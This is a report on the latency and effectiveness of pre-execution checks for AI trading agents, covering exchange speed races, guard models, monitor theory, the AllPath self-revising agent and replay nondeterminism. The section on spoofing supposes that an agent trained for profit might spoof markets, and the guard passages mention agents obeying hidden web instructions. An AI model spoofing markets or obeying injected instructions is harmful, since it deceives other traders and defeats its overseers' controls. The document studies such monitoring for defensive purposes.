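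Speed did not make up for poor decisions. The smaller models answered faster but lost money, and the larger model's return halved when Kang and colleagues compressed it too far. If a check improved an agent's decisions as much as using the larger model did, it would justify a delay of several hundred milliseconds, even under HFTBench's penalty for slowness.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested much longer delays on live prices. In it, 21 language models managed simulated portfolios for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. One portfolio held shares in 15 large US companies, and the other held contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as an interest-rate rise. Yu and colleagues then recalculated the returns as if each model had taken its positions 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days late.

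The delay reduced returns on Polymarket by about 2%. For shares, a two-day delay improved returns by 0.03%. Yu and colleagues conclude that acting late systematically hurts the agents, but their results for shares do not support that.

The test has other weaknesses. All the models traded in the same 50 days, so they provide much less evidence than 21 separate trials would. The published formula also covers fewer days as the delay grows, only 18 of the 50 for a delay of 16 days, so some of the difference may come from the missing days. And a test in whole days can't detect a signal that lasts an hour. Still, if waiting two days made almost no difference to these share portfolios, a ten-second check probably wouldn't have made much difference either.

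*OpenFinGym* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how old a price is when an agent or a check reads it. OpenFinGym, a test environment for financial agents, can receive prices as a continuous stream or by polling, which means requesting them repeatedly. For the broker Alpaca, a streamed price took 54.2 milliseconds to arrive and a polled price took 103.1 milliseconds. The stream delivered 13.53 updates a second, and polling delivered 1.40.

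The time between updates matters more than the time in transit. If updates arrive at even intervals, a streamed price is on average about 90 milliseconds old when the agent reads it, and a polled price is about 460 milliseconds old. With a stream, the check can read the latest price from local memory in about half a microsecond. Zhang and colleagues took these measurements over 60 seconds on one laptop with a wireless connection in Edinburgh, so the comparison is more informative than the exact figures. They did not measure how much money the fresher prices earned.

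### When a few microseconds decide the trade

Some traders lose an opportunity entirely if they arrive slightly late. When a share's price changes on one exchange, old offers remain on others for an instant, and fast firms race to take them before their owners can cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange using nine weeks of messages from 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, which show only the winner of a race, the exchange's messages also show the losers because they include attempts to trade or cancel that came too late. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

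Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and races accounted for 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2. A firm that competes in these races can't use a check that takes noticeably longer than its rivals' checks. But once the firm is 50 microseconds late, being a second late makes little further difference to that race. The best-time formula uses a constant cost per second, so it does not describe this kind of trading.

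An AI agent that thinks for minutes is too slow to win any race of this kind. It can still lose money in them, because fast firms race to take waiting orders that it has not cancelled. Firms outside the six most active racers supplied 58% of the offers that others took in races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 if the cost falls only on trades outside races. The higher rate is 53 cents on a $10,000 trade. This is a market-wide average for 2015, and an agent that often leaves old orders waiting would probably pay more.

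The evidence suggests that a check lasting several seconds costs very little in normal markets for an agent that chooses shares over days, but even a millisecond is too much for a firm in a speed race. Evidence is weakest for agents in between, because HFTBench assumes its penalty for delay rather than measuring it, and LiveTradeBench tests delays far longer than any check. The operator of an agent that trades on headlines over minutes would have to measure how fast the agent's signal fades.

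### Checking the slow facts first and the price last

Even when a delay costs little, the facts behind the check can go out of date. Repeating the whole check whenever the price has moved too far can be very slow. With the calm share and the 2-basis-point band, a ten-second check goes stale 44% of the time, so the agent needs 1.8 attempts on average. If each attempt takes four minutes, it needs about eight on average, and the order is ready after about half an hour.

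It is better to separate facts by how quickly they change, as SAGE-Fin does by gathering evidence early and checking again at the gateway.

| Fact | What can change it | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer allows this kind of trade | A new instruction from the customer | Before the agent starts, with an alert for changes |
| No major news about the company since the analysis | A press release | In the background, with an alert that blocks the order |
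| The account has enough cash | The agent's other orders | At the gateway, from a running total |
| The price is still acceptable | Any trade | At the gateway, from a live stream |

The last check then takes microseconds or milliseconds, and if it fails because of the price, the agent doesn't have to repeat the background work. But the firm can't reconsider the whole decision at the last moment. If a press release comes out and the alert is late, the gateway will still let the order through because the price is acceptable and there is enough cash.

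The firm also has to choose how far the price may move before an order is stopped. A band of 5.2 basis points would stop only about 5% of the calm share's orders after ten seconds, but it would let the agent pay up to 2.6 cents a share more than the price it analysed. A buyer could stop orders only when the price has risen, which would halve the number stopped. But the agent would then keep buying after a sharp fall, which might be a sign of bad news.

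### Putting the price limit and expiry in the order

With a limit order, the exchange compares the limit with the available price at the moment of the trade, so the price check cannot go stale. Programmers protect files in the same way, by combining the check and the action in a single operation.

In return, the agent may not get the shares. If the best offer was $50.00 when the agent decided, a buy order with a limit of $50.01 fails about 22% of the time after a ten-second delay, even for the calm share. The agent misses shares whose price has already risen, which include many of the cases where it was right, but still buys those that have fallen. The problem is worse for an agent trying to sell in a crash, because the price may fall below its limit and stay there.

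The limit restricts only the price, so an order that might wait in the order book also needs an expiry time. Many exchanges accept orders that trade as much as possible immediately and cancel the rest. This leaves nothing in the order book for faster traders to take, but it gives up any trade that would have become possible a second later.

### Running checks at the same time

Checks that don't depend on each other can run in parallel. If three checks take 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 seconds, running them one after another takes 1.6 seconds and running them together takes 0.8. If each second of delay costs $2, this saves $1.60 an order. Running checks in parallel requires more computing capacity, and the slowest check still determines the delay.

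Parallel checks can also use inconsistent data. One might read the account's cash just before a purchase goes through, while another reads its holdings just after, so together they would count both the new shares and the money spent on them. The firm can avoid this by giving every check the same saved copy of the account, but then they all rely on data as old as that copy, so the gateway would still have to compare the order with the current totals before sending it.

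A riskier version sends the order while the checks are still running and cancels it if one of them fails. This removes the delay, but it doesn't protect against a bad order that trades immediately, because a one-second check can't cancel a purchase that the exchange completed in a millisecond. The method makes some sense for a limit order well away from the current price, because the order is unlikely to trade before the check finishes. That assumption is least reliable in a crash, when prices move furthest.

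### Changing how the exchange handles time

All these remedies work within the market's existing rules. Budish, Cramton and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that a flaw in market design causes the race for speed. An exchange processes orders one at a time as they arrive, so someone always profits from being first, even if many traders learn the same news at the same moment.

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. An order that arrives 5 microseconds before another in the same interval gains no advantage. A firm could therefore spend 50 milliseconds on a check without losing out, as long as the order still arrived before the auction. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races between fast traders would cut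 the cost of trading by 17%, as measured by the spread investors actually pay.

Traders would have to wait for the next auction instead of executing immediately. The change would also do little for slow agents, because they would miss a hundred auctions during a ten-second check, and the price could move in each. No firm can make the change alone, because the exchange has to change its rules.

Exchanges can also slow trading down deliberately. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals for such "speed bumps" from the Investors' Exchange in 2015, the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016, and three other markets in 2019. If the delay applies equally to all orders, a firm that spends longer on checks still falls behind faster firms. If it applies only to traders taking existing offers, it protects agents whose offers are waiting, provided they can cancel within the delay. It also makes those offers less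 dependable for everyone else.

It is also uncertain whether a slower exchange makes trading cheaper. In *Need for Speed?*, Menkveld and Zoican (2016) analysed the effects of making an exchange faster. Higher speed lets firms that offer to buy and sell update their prices sooner after news, which reduces their risk and narrows the spread. It also raises the chance that they trade with fast speculators rather than ordinary investors, which widens the spread. The net effect depends on how often news arrives compared with how often ordinary investors trade, so the same speed bump could help investors in one share and hurt them in another.

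A speed bump also delays the order after the firm's own gateway has checked it. If the exchange holds an order for three milliseconds, every fact the gateway confirmed is three milliseconds older when the order takes effect. The only firm checks that still apply by then are the limits written into the order itself.

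## What can be verified in the time available

A price limit in an order protects the agent only from a bad price. The order may still be for too many shares, duplicate an earlier one, or be based on news that the agent misread. Whether a fast check can find these faults depends on what information it needs.

### Four kinds of check

| What the check compares | Example | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
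| The order with a fixed number | Is it for more than 10,000 shares? | Under a microsecond in hardware |
| The order with the account | Would it exceed the credit limit? | Microseconds, if the gateway stores the totals |
| The order with earlier orders | Is this the 50th identical order in a minute? | Microseconds for a counter, up to a day or more for suspected manipulation |
| The order with the reasons for it | Did the company really raise its profit forecast? | Hundredths of a second to several seconds for a model, minutes to hours for a person |

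Sellers of trading equipment claim that checks on the order alone take less than 10 microseconds. NanoSpeed has a chip that tests quantity, value and price in under half a microsecond, according to WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE*. Fixnetix claims more than 20 checks in under 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), A-Team Insight reports. Nasdaq's software gateway takes less than 10 microseconds, according to WatersTechnology's *TradeGuard is Nasdaq's New Risk Management Product*. Even a delay of 100 microseconds would matter only to firms that compete on speed. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the record for turning market data into an order is 13.9 nanoseconds, on a chip that runs no language model. A 100-nanosecond check would take about seven times as long as that decision.

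Searching text takes longer than comparing numbers, but it is still fast. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a filter that scans an agent's prompt for fixed patterns took about 240 microseconds. A similar filter could look for the name of a share that the customer has banned.

Checking a count of past orders is also fast, because the count is a stored number. The European Commission's regulation requires such a count for repeated trades. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system must switch off until a designated member of staff restarts it.

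In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, asks for a related check on large orders that a program splits into small ones. ESMA wrote this non-binding guidance after inspections that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. Suppose a program has to buy 1,000 shares in orders of 100, and a bug prevents it from recording its fills, so it keeps buying. A cap of 500 shares per order would not stop it, but checking a running total against the original 1,000 would block the 11th order.

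Market manipulation is harder to recognise than disorderly trading, and the regulation allows until the next trading day for an alert about it, rather than five seconds. Staff who receive a manipulation alert then have to compare it with the firm's other trades. A separate regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets the same five-second limit for exchanges' alerts about disorderly trading.

### Using a model to check the reasons

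A firm usually needs a second language model, called a *guard*, to compare an order with the agent's reasons. The guard reads the proposed action and its context. Several developers have timed guards for AI agents in general. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one that writes almost nothing, so it spends nearly all of its time reading. The guard in *Safety Sentry* (2026) gives a decision and a reason, and may add a question for the operator. The same paper also timed Llama Guard 3, which answers only "safe" or "unsafe". *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that writes about 196 tokens (pieces of words) per check. TRIAD, the system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), sends its objections back to the agent, which must then plan again.

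| Guard | Output | Time added per check |
|---|---|---|
| *Persona Guardrail* | Almost no text | About 0.02 seconds (median) |
| Llama Guard 3 | "Safe" or "unsafe" | 0.15 seconds |
| *StepGuard* | About 196 tokens | 0.60 seconds |
| *Safety Sentry* | About 78 tokens | 1.57 seconds |
| TRIAD | Feedback and, if needed, a new plan | 5.10 seconds on average, 24.17 at most |

The hardware and tasks differ, so small differences in the table mean little. The time for Persona Guardrail also excludes network delay, and one call in ten took longer than about 0.06 seconds. But Llama Guard and Safety Sentry ran on the same type of processor, and the verdict with a reason took ten times as long as the verdict alone. A trading firm could ask for the verdict first and have the guard write its explanation after the order is sent. This could make the verdicts worse, because some models judge better when they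 write out their reasoning before they answer.

Prices can move during these delays. By the calculation in the previous section, a one-cent price band on the calm $50 share lapses about 5% of the time during a 1.57-second check and 28% of the time during a 5.10-second check.

Some developers save time by checking less often. The guard in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) checks only the agent's final reply, because checking before every action would slow the agent down too much. This suits an assistant that answers questions, but a trading agent places its order before it writes a final reply, so the guard would run too late to stop the order.

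A slower guard isn't necessarily better. *ToolSafe* (2026) compared a new guard model with AGrail, an agent that works through checklists before it decides. AGrail took about eight times as long per check and was substantially worse at spotting unsafe actions. However, the comparison comes from the team that built the faster guard, and AGrail's developers may have designed it for narrower tasks.

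All these guards look for unsafe behaviour in general, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page, and their timings were not measured on trades. A guard for trading could catch an invented or misread fact, but would usually miss a mistaken opinion about the market. Suppose an agent wants to buy 200 shares because the company raised its profit forecast this morning. A guard can find the press release and confirm that the forecast went up, probably within a few seconds. It can't confirm that the shares are worth buying, since other traders may have read the same press release an hour ago and already pushed up the price.

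### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced in advance, however long the check takes. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before a violation. An order gateway is this kind of monitor. It has a record of the agent's past actions, but no information about what the agent will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

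Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point. More exactly, if a run σ breaks the rule, there must be a step i such that

σ[1..i] followed by τ breaks the rule, for every τ

where σ[1..i] is the first i steps of the run and τ is any way it could continue. Once the agent has taken step i, nothing it does later can put things right. Computer scientists call such a rule a *safety property*. Basin and colleagues (2012) give a plainer version with two conditions. The sequence of actions has to be enough to decide whether the agent complied, and a run that complies can't have contained a violation earlier on.

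| Rule | When does a violation become definite? |
|---|---|
| Never have more than $1 million in orders and holdings | With the order that takes the total over $1 million |
| Close every position eventually | Never, because the agent could still close it later |
| Close every position within ten minutes | When the ten minutes run out |
| Never place an order with the intention of cancelling it | Never, if the monitor has only the orders |

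If a rule says that something must eventually happen, adding a deadline lets a monitor test it. Schneider gives the example of access to a computer. No monitor can enforce a rule that nobody waits forever, but a rule that nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds is a safety property.

A definite point of violation is necessary for enforcement but not sufficient, as Schneider also notes. If the monitor stops the agent when the ten minutes run out, the position is still open. A rule that a position must never lose more than 3% has the same weakness, because it is broken by a price move, which the gateway can't block. A firm can therefore enforce a cap on what its agent buys, but a cap on losses only triggers a response after the loss has happened.

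A monitor that can hold back an action can enforce somewhat more than one that can only stop the program. For instance, a firm may require every purchase to come with a sale that protects against a fall in price. The gateway can hold the purchase order until the matching sale arrives and then send both, although the purchase order gets older while it waits.

### Spoofing and the problem of intent

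Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade, to give a false impression of supply or demand. A 2010 US law defines the offence by the intent to cancel, so any fast check is poorly suited to detecting it.

Two traders might each offer to buy 5,000 shares at $49.98 and cancel 0.8 seconds later. One cancels because bad news has just come out, while the other never wanted the shares and hoped to tempt other buyers into paying more. If the gateway has identical records of the two traders, no rule based on those records can allow one and block the other. The traders differ in what they would have done without the news, which a record of one run doesn't show.

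A firm can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on cancelling any order within its first second. Every violation of that rule happens at a definite point. But the ban also applies to the honest trader, who must leave an order in the book while the price falls, and a spoofer can get round it by waiting 1.1 seconds. Schneider warns that a stricter substitute may also forbid acceptable behaviour, and gives the extreme case of a rule that forbids everything.

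The other option is to look for evidence outside the orders. Michael Coscia, a trader whom a US court sentenced to three years in prison, used a program designed to place large orders and quickly cancel them. Anyone who read its code could have learned more about his intentions than the gateway could detect from any one order. An AI agent's written plan might be equally revealing if it includes "cancel once the price has moved", and a guard could then block the order. But an agent can also spoof without writing down such a plan, for example if its developers trained it to make a profit and spoofing happened to be profitable. A review of many days' orders would be more likely to detect this.

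### Two orders under one limit

Even a simple limit can fail when two orders arrive together. Suppose a firm caps an account's exposure at $1,000,000, and the account already has $900,000 at risk. Two agents each propose to buy $80,000 of shares, and the gateway checks both orders against the same snapshot of the account. Both orders pass, because each alone would raise exposure to only $980,000, but together they raise it to $1,060,000. The gateway can avoid this by *reserving* exposure, which means adding each approved order to the total before checking the next one.

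| | Same snapshot for both | With a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| First order | $900,000 + $80,000 = $980,000, passes | $980,000, passes, and the total becomes $980,000 |
| Second order | $900,000 + $80,000 = $980,000, passes | $980,000 + $80,000 = $1,060,000, refused |
| Exposure if all approved orders trade | $1,060,000 | $980,000 |

Both results in the snapshot column are calculated correctly, but the account still ends up $60,000 over its limit. Ten such orders would put it $700,000 over. The EU regulation deals with this by requiring firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it, much as SEC Rule 15c3-5 does.

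The gateway has to do the comparison and the addition as a single operation that nothing can interrupt, or the two orders could still both pass. It also has to release what the agent doesn't use. If $48,000 of the first order trades and the agent cancels the rest, $32,000 becomes available again. After a timeout, it may be unclear whether the exchange received the order. The gateway then has to keep the reservation until that is settled, and meanwhile the account has less room to trade than it should.

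With one gateway, the reservation adds very little time. A second gateway in another building adds much more, because both need the same total. If the two are 50 kilometres apart, a message through optical fibre takes about 0.25 milliseconds each way, so getting approval from the other gateway takes at least half a millisecond, a thousand times as long as NanoSpeed's claimed half a microsecond. Between London and New York, the round trip takes at least 56 milliseconds.

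A firm can avoid the messages by splitting the remaining $100,000 between the two gateways in advance, as a broker may split a client's limit among exchanges. But with $50,000 each, both gateways would reject an order for $80,000. Moving unused allowance between them in the background helps when orders come slowly, but it helps least when both are busy.

Slow checks make the shortage worse if the firm reserves exposure too early. Suppose the gateway reserves $80,000 and then waits 1.57 seconds for a guard. No other order of that size fits under the limit until the guard finishes, so the guard can review at most 38 such orders a minute for that account, even if it rejects every one. It is better to run the guard first and reserve the exposure last.

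### A thousand good orders blocked

A check also has to leave good orders alone, and this is difficult when nearly all orders are good. Suppose a firm sends a million orders, ten of which are faulty, and uses a check that catches every faulty order but wrongly blocks one good order in a thousand. The number of good orders it blocks is

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

so only 10 of the 1,010 blocked orders, about 1%, have anything wrong with them. For half of the blocked orders to be faulty, the check could wrongly block only one good order in 100,000.

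The check may still be worthwhile. If each wrongly blocked order gives up $20 in profit, the false alarms cost $20,000, so the check saves money overall as long as a faulty order loses more than $2,000 on average. It would save far more than it costs for the runaway program in the SEC's example, but it would lose money for an agent whose only fault is losing $2 a trade by reacting late.

More checks produce more false alarms. An order that goes through several monitors in a row has to satisfy the rules of every one. If ten checks each wrongly block one good order in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block almost 10,000 of every million good orders.

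One remedy is to let a person overrule the check. The EU regulation permits this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the firm's risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. Reviewing 1,010 blocked orders at two minutes each would take almost 34 hours of staff time, and a reviewer with a queue that long may approve orders without examining them.

ESMA therefore separates *hard blocks*, which a trader may not override or evade by splitting the order, from *soft blocks*, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. It recommends that dismissing a soft block should require some action from the trader, such as retyping the order. The extra effort makes a person stop and look. An AI agent allowed to dismiss the warning itself could resubmit the order in milliseconds without reconsidering it, so an agent's soft blocks have to go to a person or a separate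 guard.

A guard could also review only the orders a fast check has blocked. At 1.57 seconds each, reviewing the 1,010 blocked orders would take about 26 minutes of computing time, compared with 18 days for all million orders. If the guard releases 99% of the good orders and none of the faulty ones, about ten good orders stay blocked along with the ten faulty ones. This only works for faults the fast check can detect, so an order based on a misread headline would never reach the guard.

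### AllPath, a trading agent that rewrites its own rules

Most evidence on these checks comes from simulations or from agents that do not trade. An exception is AllPath, a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports what the agent's checks caught and missed over seven and a half weeks. The agent made only paper trades in its own account, at live market prices. A second account mirrored the operator's real holdings without sending orders.

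Each AllPath strategy is a file with a reason for holding a share and a list of rules, such as "sell everything if the price drops below $170". During market hours, ordinary code compares the rules with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Every night a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the strategies.

The system has three layers of checks. The first is code, which enforces caps on each order's value and on the number of trades a day. For each proposed change to a strategy, the code also checks that the file has not changed since the model read it, that the version number goes up, and that the model has not altered the settings that determine whether the strategy is active and how far it can trade without approval. The second layer is the model's nightly review, which is limited to 12 rounds of investigation by default and has no tools for placing orders. The third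 is a person, also the paper's first author, who makes the decisions that depend on judgment.

For the first two and a half weeks, every change proposed in the nightly review needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the six proposals and vetoed two, although all six had passed the code's tests. Both vetoed proposals would have bought shares in chip companies near the current price, after a rise had left the planned purchases out of reach. The operator believed that the chip industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall. Zhang and Li do not report whether that turned out to be right, so the vetoes show only that the operator applied a different standard from the code, not necessarily a better one.

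For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect without approval if they passed the code's tests. The system applied 56 changes, each within about two minutes, and the code rejected none. Those changes added 19 rules, 11 of which the operator later removed, after a median of eight days.

The 11 removals may overstate how many of the agent's new rules the operator found to be bad. Four of them concerned a single idea, a rule for selling options that the agent had added to four strategies on the same night. Zhang and Li also point out that an operator may remove a sound rule while reorganising a strategy. The delay before review is more informative. After the approval step ended, the operator still reviewed the agent's work, but only about a week later, and the agent could have traded on a bad rule in the meantime.

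### What passed every check

One of AllPath's worst failures involved no order. Four strategies had the status "draft" for several days, and the code that monitors prices skips drafts, so none of their stop-losses was working. Every screen displayed the strategies as normal, and the operator found the problem by hand. A check on orders can't catch this kind of fault, because it only runs when the agent tries to trade. AllPath now labels such strategies "not monitored" and displays how long ago the monitoring code last ran.

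In another case, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number. AllPath recorded the order as sent, and so used up five single-use rules on trades that never took place. The operator noticed while reading the journal. The fix was to treat a reply without an order number as an error.

The agent itself found a third fault during its nightly review. A strategy for shares in the chipmaker Nvidia was meant to allow purchases only when the holding was below 12% of the account, but the rule was written as "less than 12" while the system expressed 12% as 0.12. A holding can never exceed 1 on that scale, so the rule could not block any purchase. The agent proposed a correction, which the operator approved.

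AllPath's record also includes cases where code worked. The code caught a corrupted price from a data feed, and it sent an analysis it could not interpret to a person instead of acting on it. Before release, a reviewer testing attacks on the system found that an order could be executed twice if it was approved twice at nearly the same moment. This is another form of the shared-limit problem, and the fix was again a single uninterruptible operation.

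Human approval was slow. The six decisions on strategy changes took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days over a weekend. Twelve share orders also needed approval, and the operator approved 11. In its notes, the agent put the delay for such orders at 20 to 120 minutes. In one example it gave, a rule to sell shares in Micron, another chipmaker, above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038.

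These results come from one operator, one broker and an account with no money at stake. A person who could lose real savings might well approve faster or veto more. The market also changed between the two periods, so simply comparing them is unreliable. AllPath reads prices at most once every 15 minutes, so its record contains almost no evidence about checks that must finish within seconds.

### Whether a gate that rejects nothing is useful

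The timing of AllPath's tests partly explains why there were 56 changes and no rejections. AllPath runs most of its tests when the model proposes a change and again when the change takes effect. Only two minutes separated the two rounds, so a proposal that had passed the first had little time to fail the second. The lack of rejections is therefore not enough to show that pre-execution checks do nothing, and it does not cover the separate caps on orders.

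Supporters have a stronger reply, which is that a gate may earn its keep by stopping one disaster in several years. Suppose one proposal in a thousand would lose $50,000 and the gate stops it. The gate is then worth $50 per proposal on average, yet the chance of seeing no rejection in 56 proposals is

0.999^56 ≈ 95%

If the true rejection rate were as high as 5%, a run of 56 proposals without a rejection would still happen about 6% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 proposals in a row without a rejection, or roughly five years at AllPath's pace.

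By the same arithmetic, supporters cannot count the quiet weeks in their favour. A working gate that has had nothing to stop produces the same record as a broken one. The Nvidia limit, for example, was broken and never blocked anything. AllPath's emergency brake, which restores human approval after a large loss, did not trip in the five weeks, so nobody knows from experience whether it works.

Firms can test their checks before a disaster by sending deliberately faulty orders to the gateway in a test environment and counting how many get through. A check that takes microseconds and rarely blocks a good order is worth keeping even if it has only a small chance of preventing a large loss. A guard that adds seconds to every order needs stronger evidence, which the test could provide if it included orders with false reasons as well as excessive sizes. A test purchase for an account that already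 held 15% in Nvidia would have exposed the faulty limit immediately.

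## What a replay can and cannot establish

A firm can send test orders to see how its gateway behaves now, but to find out why an order went wrong last week, it has to work from its record of that day. Re-running the ordinary code around the model is fairly straightforward, and both Faramesh and QuantHarness do it. The disputed questions are whether the model would decide the same way again, whether the record is complete, whether a check would have finished in time, and what the market would have done if the order had been different.

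### Why a model can answer differently the second time

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, giving every possible token a score at each step. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should then produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

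The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper line, 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, so it disappears.

The chips that run a language model add up long lists of numbers for every token. To save time, they change the order of the additions according to the *batch size*, the number of requests they are processing together. The result is the same every time for a given batch size, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change one customer's answer.

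These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. If "buy" scores 10.002 and "hold" scores 10.001, a rounding difference of 0.002 can reverse the decision. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

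Once one token has changed, the rest of the answer usually changes too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests a second. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most differed again almost immediately. A replay can diverge in the same way. If an agent made its decision on a busy server during a market crash and a reviewer repeats it on a quiet one at night, the batch sizes will probably differ.

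The output of an agent that answers in one word will rarely change in a replay. If the agent first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, the replay will probably produce different text, although the agent may still reach the same conclusion.

### Making the model repeat itself

One remedy is to keep the order of the additions fixed, whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fixed order.

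vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running open models, now offer modes of this kind, but they can be expensive. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, of which only one needed a repeatable answer. Switching to the repeatable mode slowed the whole group from 931 tokens a second to 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% of a server's output. LLM-42 reduces the cost by generating text at full speed, recomputing it in blocks of fixed size, and going back to the last matching token if the results differ. It does this only for requests that need it. A trading firm could use it for decisions that lead to orders and skip it for background reading, but the recomputing happens before the answer is released, so it uses up part of the latency budget.

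The repeatable modes also don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four configurations of vLLM and SGLang. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four gave identical results in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every type of test. The tests compared the models' scores down to the last bit, so many of the mismatches might not change a decision. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons, and its main parts have a computer-checked proof.

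Another remedy is to record the conditions of the original run and recreate them in the replay. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that, except with some compressed models, ordinary software repeats its results exactly if the reviewer uses the same type of chip, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the log needs one extra number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the chips' exact results. It reproduced a full pass through one small model, so a reviewer may not always need the original type of chip.

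A firm can use these methods if it runs the model itself or its supplier cooperates. According to *DiFR* (2025), commercial services often use several types of chip and custom software. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually can't find out which chip produced an answer, but can still repeat the decision many times and count the results. If 17 of 20 replays end in "buy", the original purchase was typical of the agent. If only one does, either the agent acted unusually or the record lacks something that influenced it.

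### The same decision by a different route

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how often financial agents behave the same way when rerun, using 2,957 recorded runs of two synthetic tasks. The agents assessed alerts about suspicious transactions in one task and handled errors in financial data in the other. Neither task involved trading. The study introduces the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), which compares runs at several levels of detail. The examples in this table apply those levels to a trading agent.

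| Level | Two runs match if | A difference this level misses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Both end in "buy" | Only one run looked up the holding |
| Set of tools | Both looked up the price and the holding | One looked up the price after deciding how much to buy |
| Sequence of tools | Both made the same lookups in the same order | One looked up the wrong share |
| Sequence with inputs | Both asked the same questions | The holding changed between the runs |
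| Sequence with inputs and results | Both also received the same answers | The model interpreted the answers differently |

How consistent an agent appears depends heavily on whether its decisions or its tool sequences are compared. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data errors three times each. All three runs ended in the same decision for 84% of the errors, but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. When one record contained a negative trade price, the model quarantined it in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. In three of the transaction alerts, GPT-OSS 20B used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

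These percentages count a case only if every run agrees, so they fall as the number of runs rises. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer 10% of the time. The chance that k independent runs all agree is

0.9^k + 0.1^k

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The model is equally reliable in both cases. DFAH ran models on local computers eight times and commercial models three times, so its results can't be used to rank them. For a reviewer, the formula means that three matching replays are weak evidence of a stable decision.

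Sonnet 4 and the other models in that study are now out of date. A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), ran two newer models in July 2026, three times on each of 100 cases covering the same two tasks. It also collected more detailed records.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Sequence of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Sequence with inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

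Each figure is the average share of runs that gave the most common result, so it isn't comparable with the 84% and 26% above. With three runs, this share can't be lower than 33%, so 45% is low. Some of the variation is harmless, because a reason worded differently counts as a different input. But in one case, Sonnet 5 used two different terms across three runs to search the history of fixes. One run found nothing, and the other two found an entry that covered 50 earlier cases. All three then referred the problem to a person.

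The agents in these tests could choose their own tools and had no fixed sampling settings, so rounding is only one possible cause of the variation. In a separate test, two smaller models had to use the same four tools in every case. In each case with complete records, they repeated their decisions and tool sequences exactly all eight times. A firm can therefore probably make an agent's decisions easier to replay by giving the agent less freedom.

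Getting the same decision on replay doesn't show that the decision was right. In a test of matching accounts, the small model Granite 4.1 3B chose "investigate" in all three runs for a difference of $20, although the rules required it to escalate any difference of $10 or more. Comparing the runs only with each other would not have revealed the error.

### What a missing record hides

A replay also depends on what the firm kept, and the original DFAH study shows how easily a record can lose important information. When runs of the same case ended in different decisions, the software rewrote their logs with an empty list of tool results, deleting evidence that could have helped explain the disagreement. When it couldn't read a model's decision, it filled in a default answer without marking it as one. The logs also list a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software never sent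 that setting. Khatchadourian discloses all three faults and limits the analysis to decisions and tool names.

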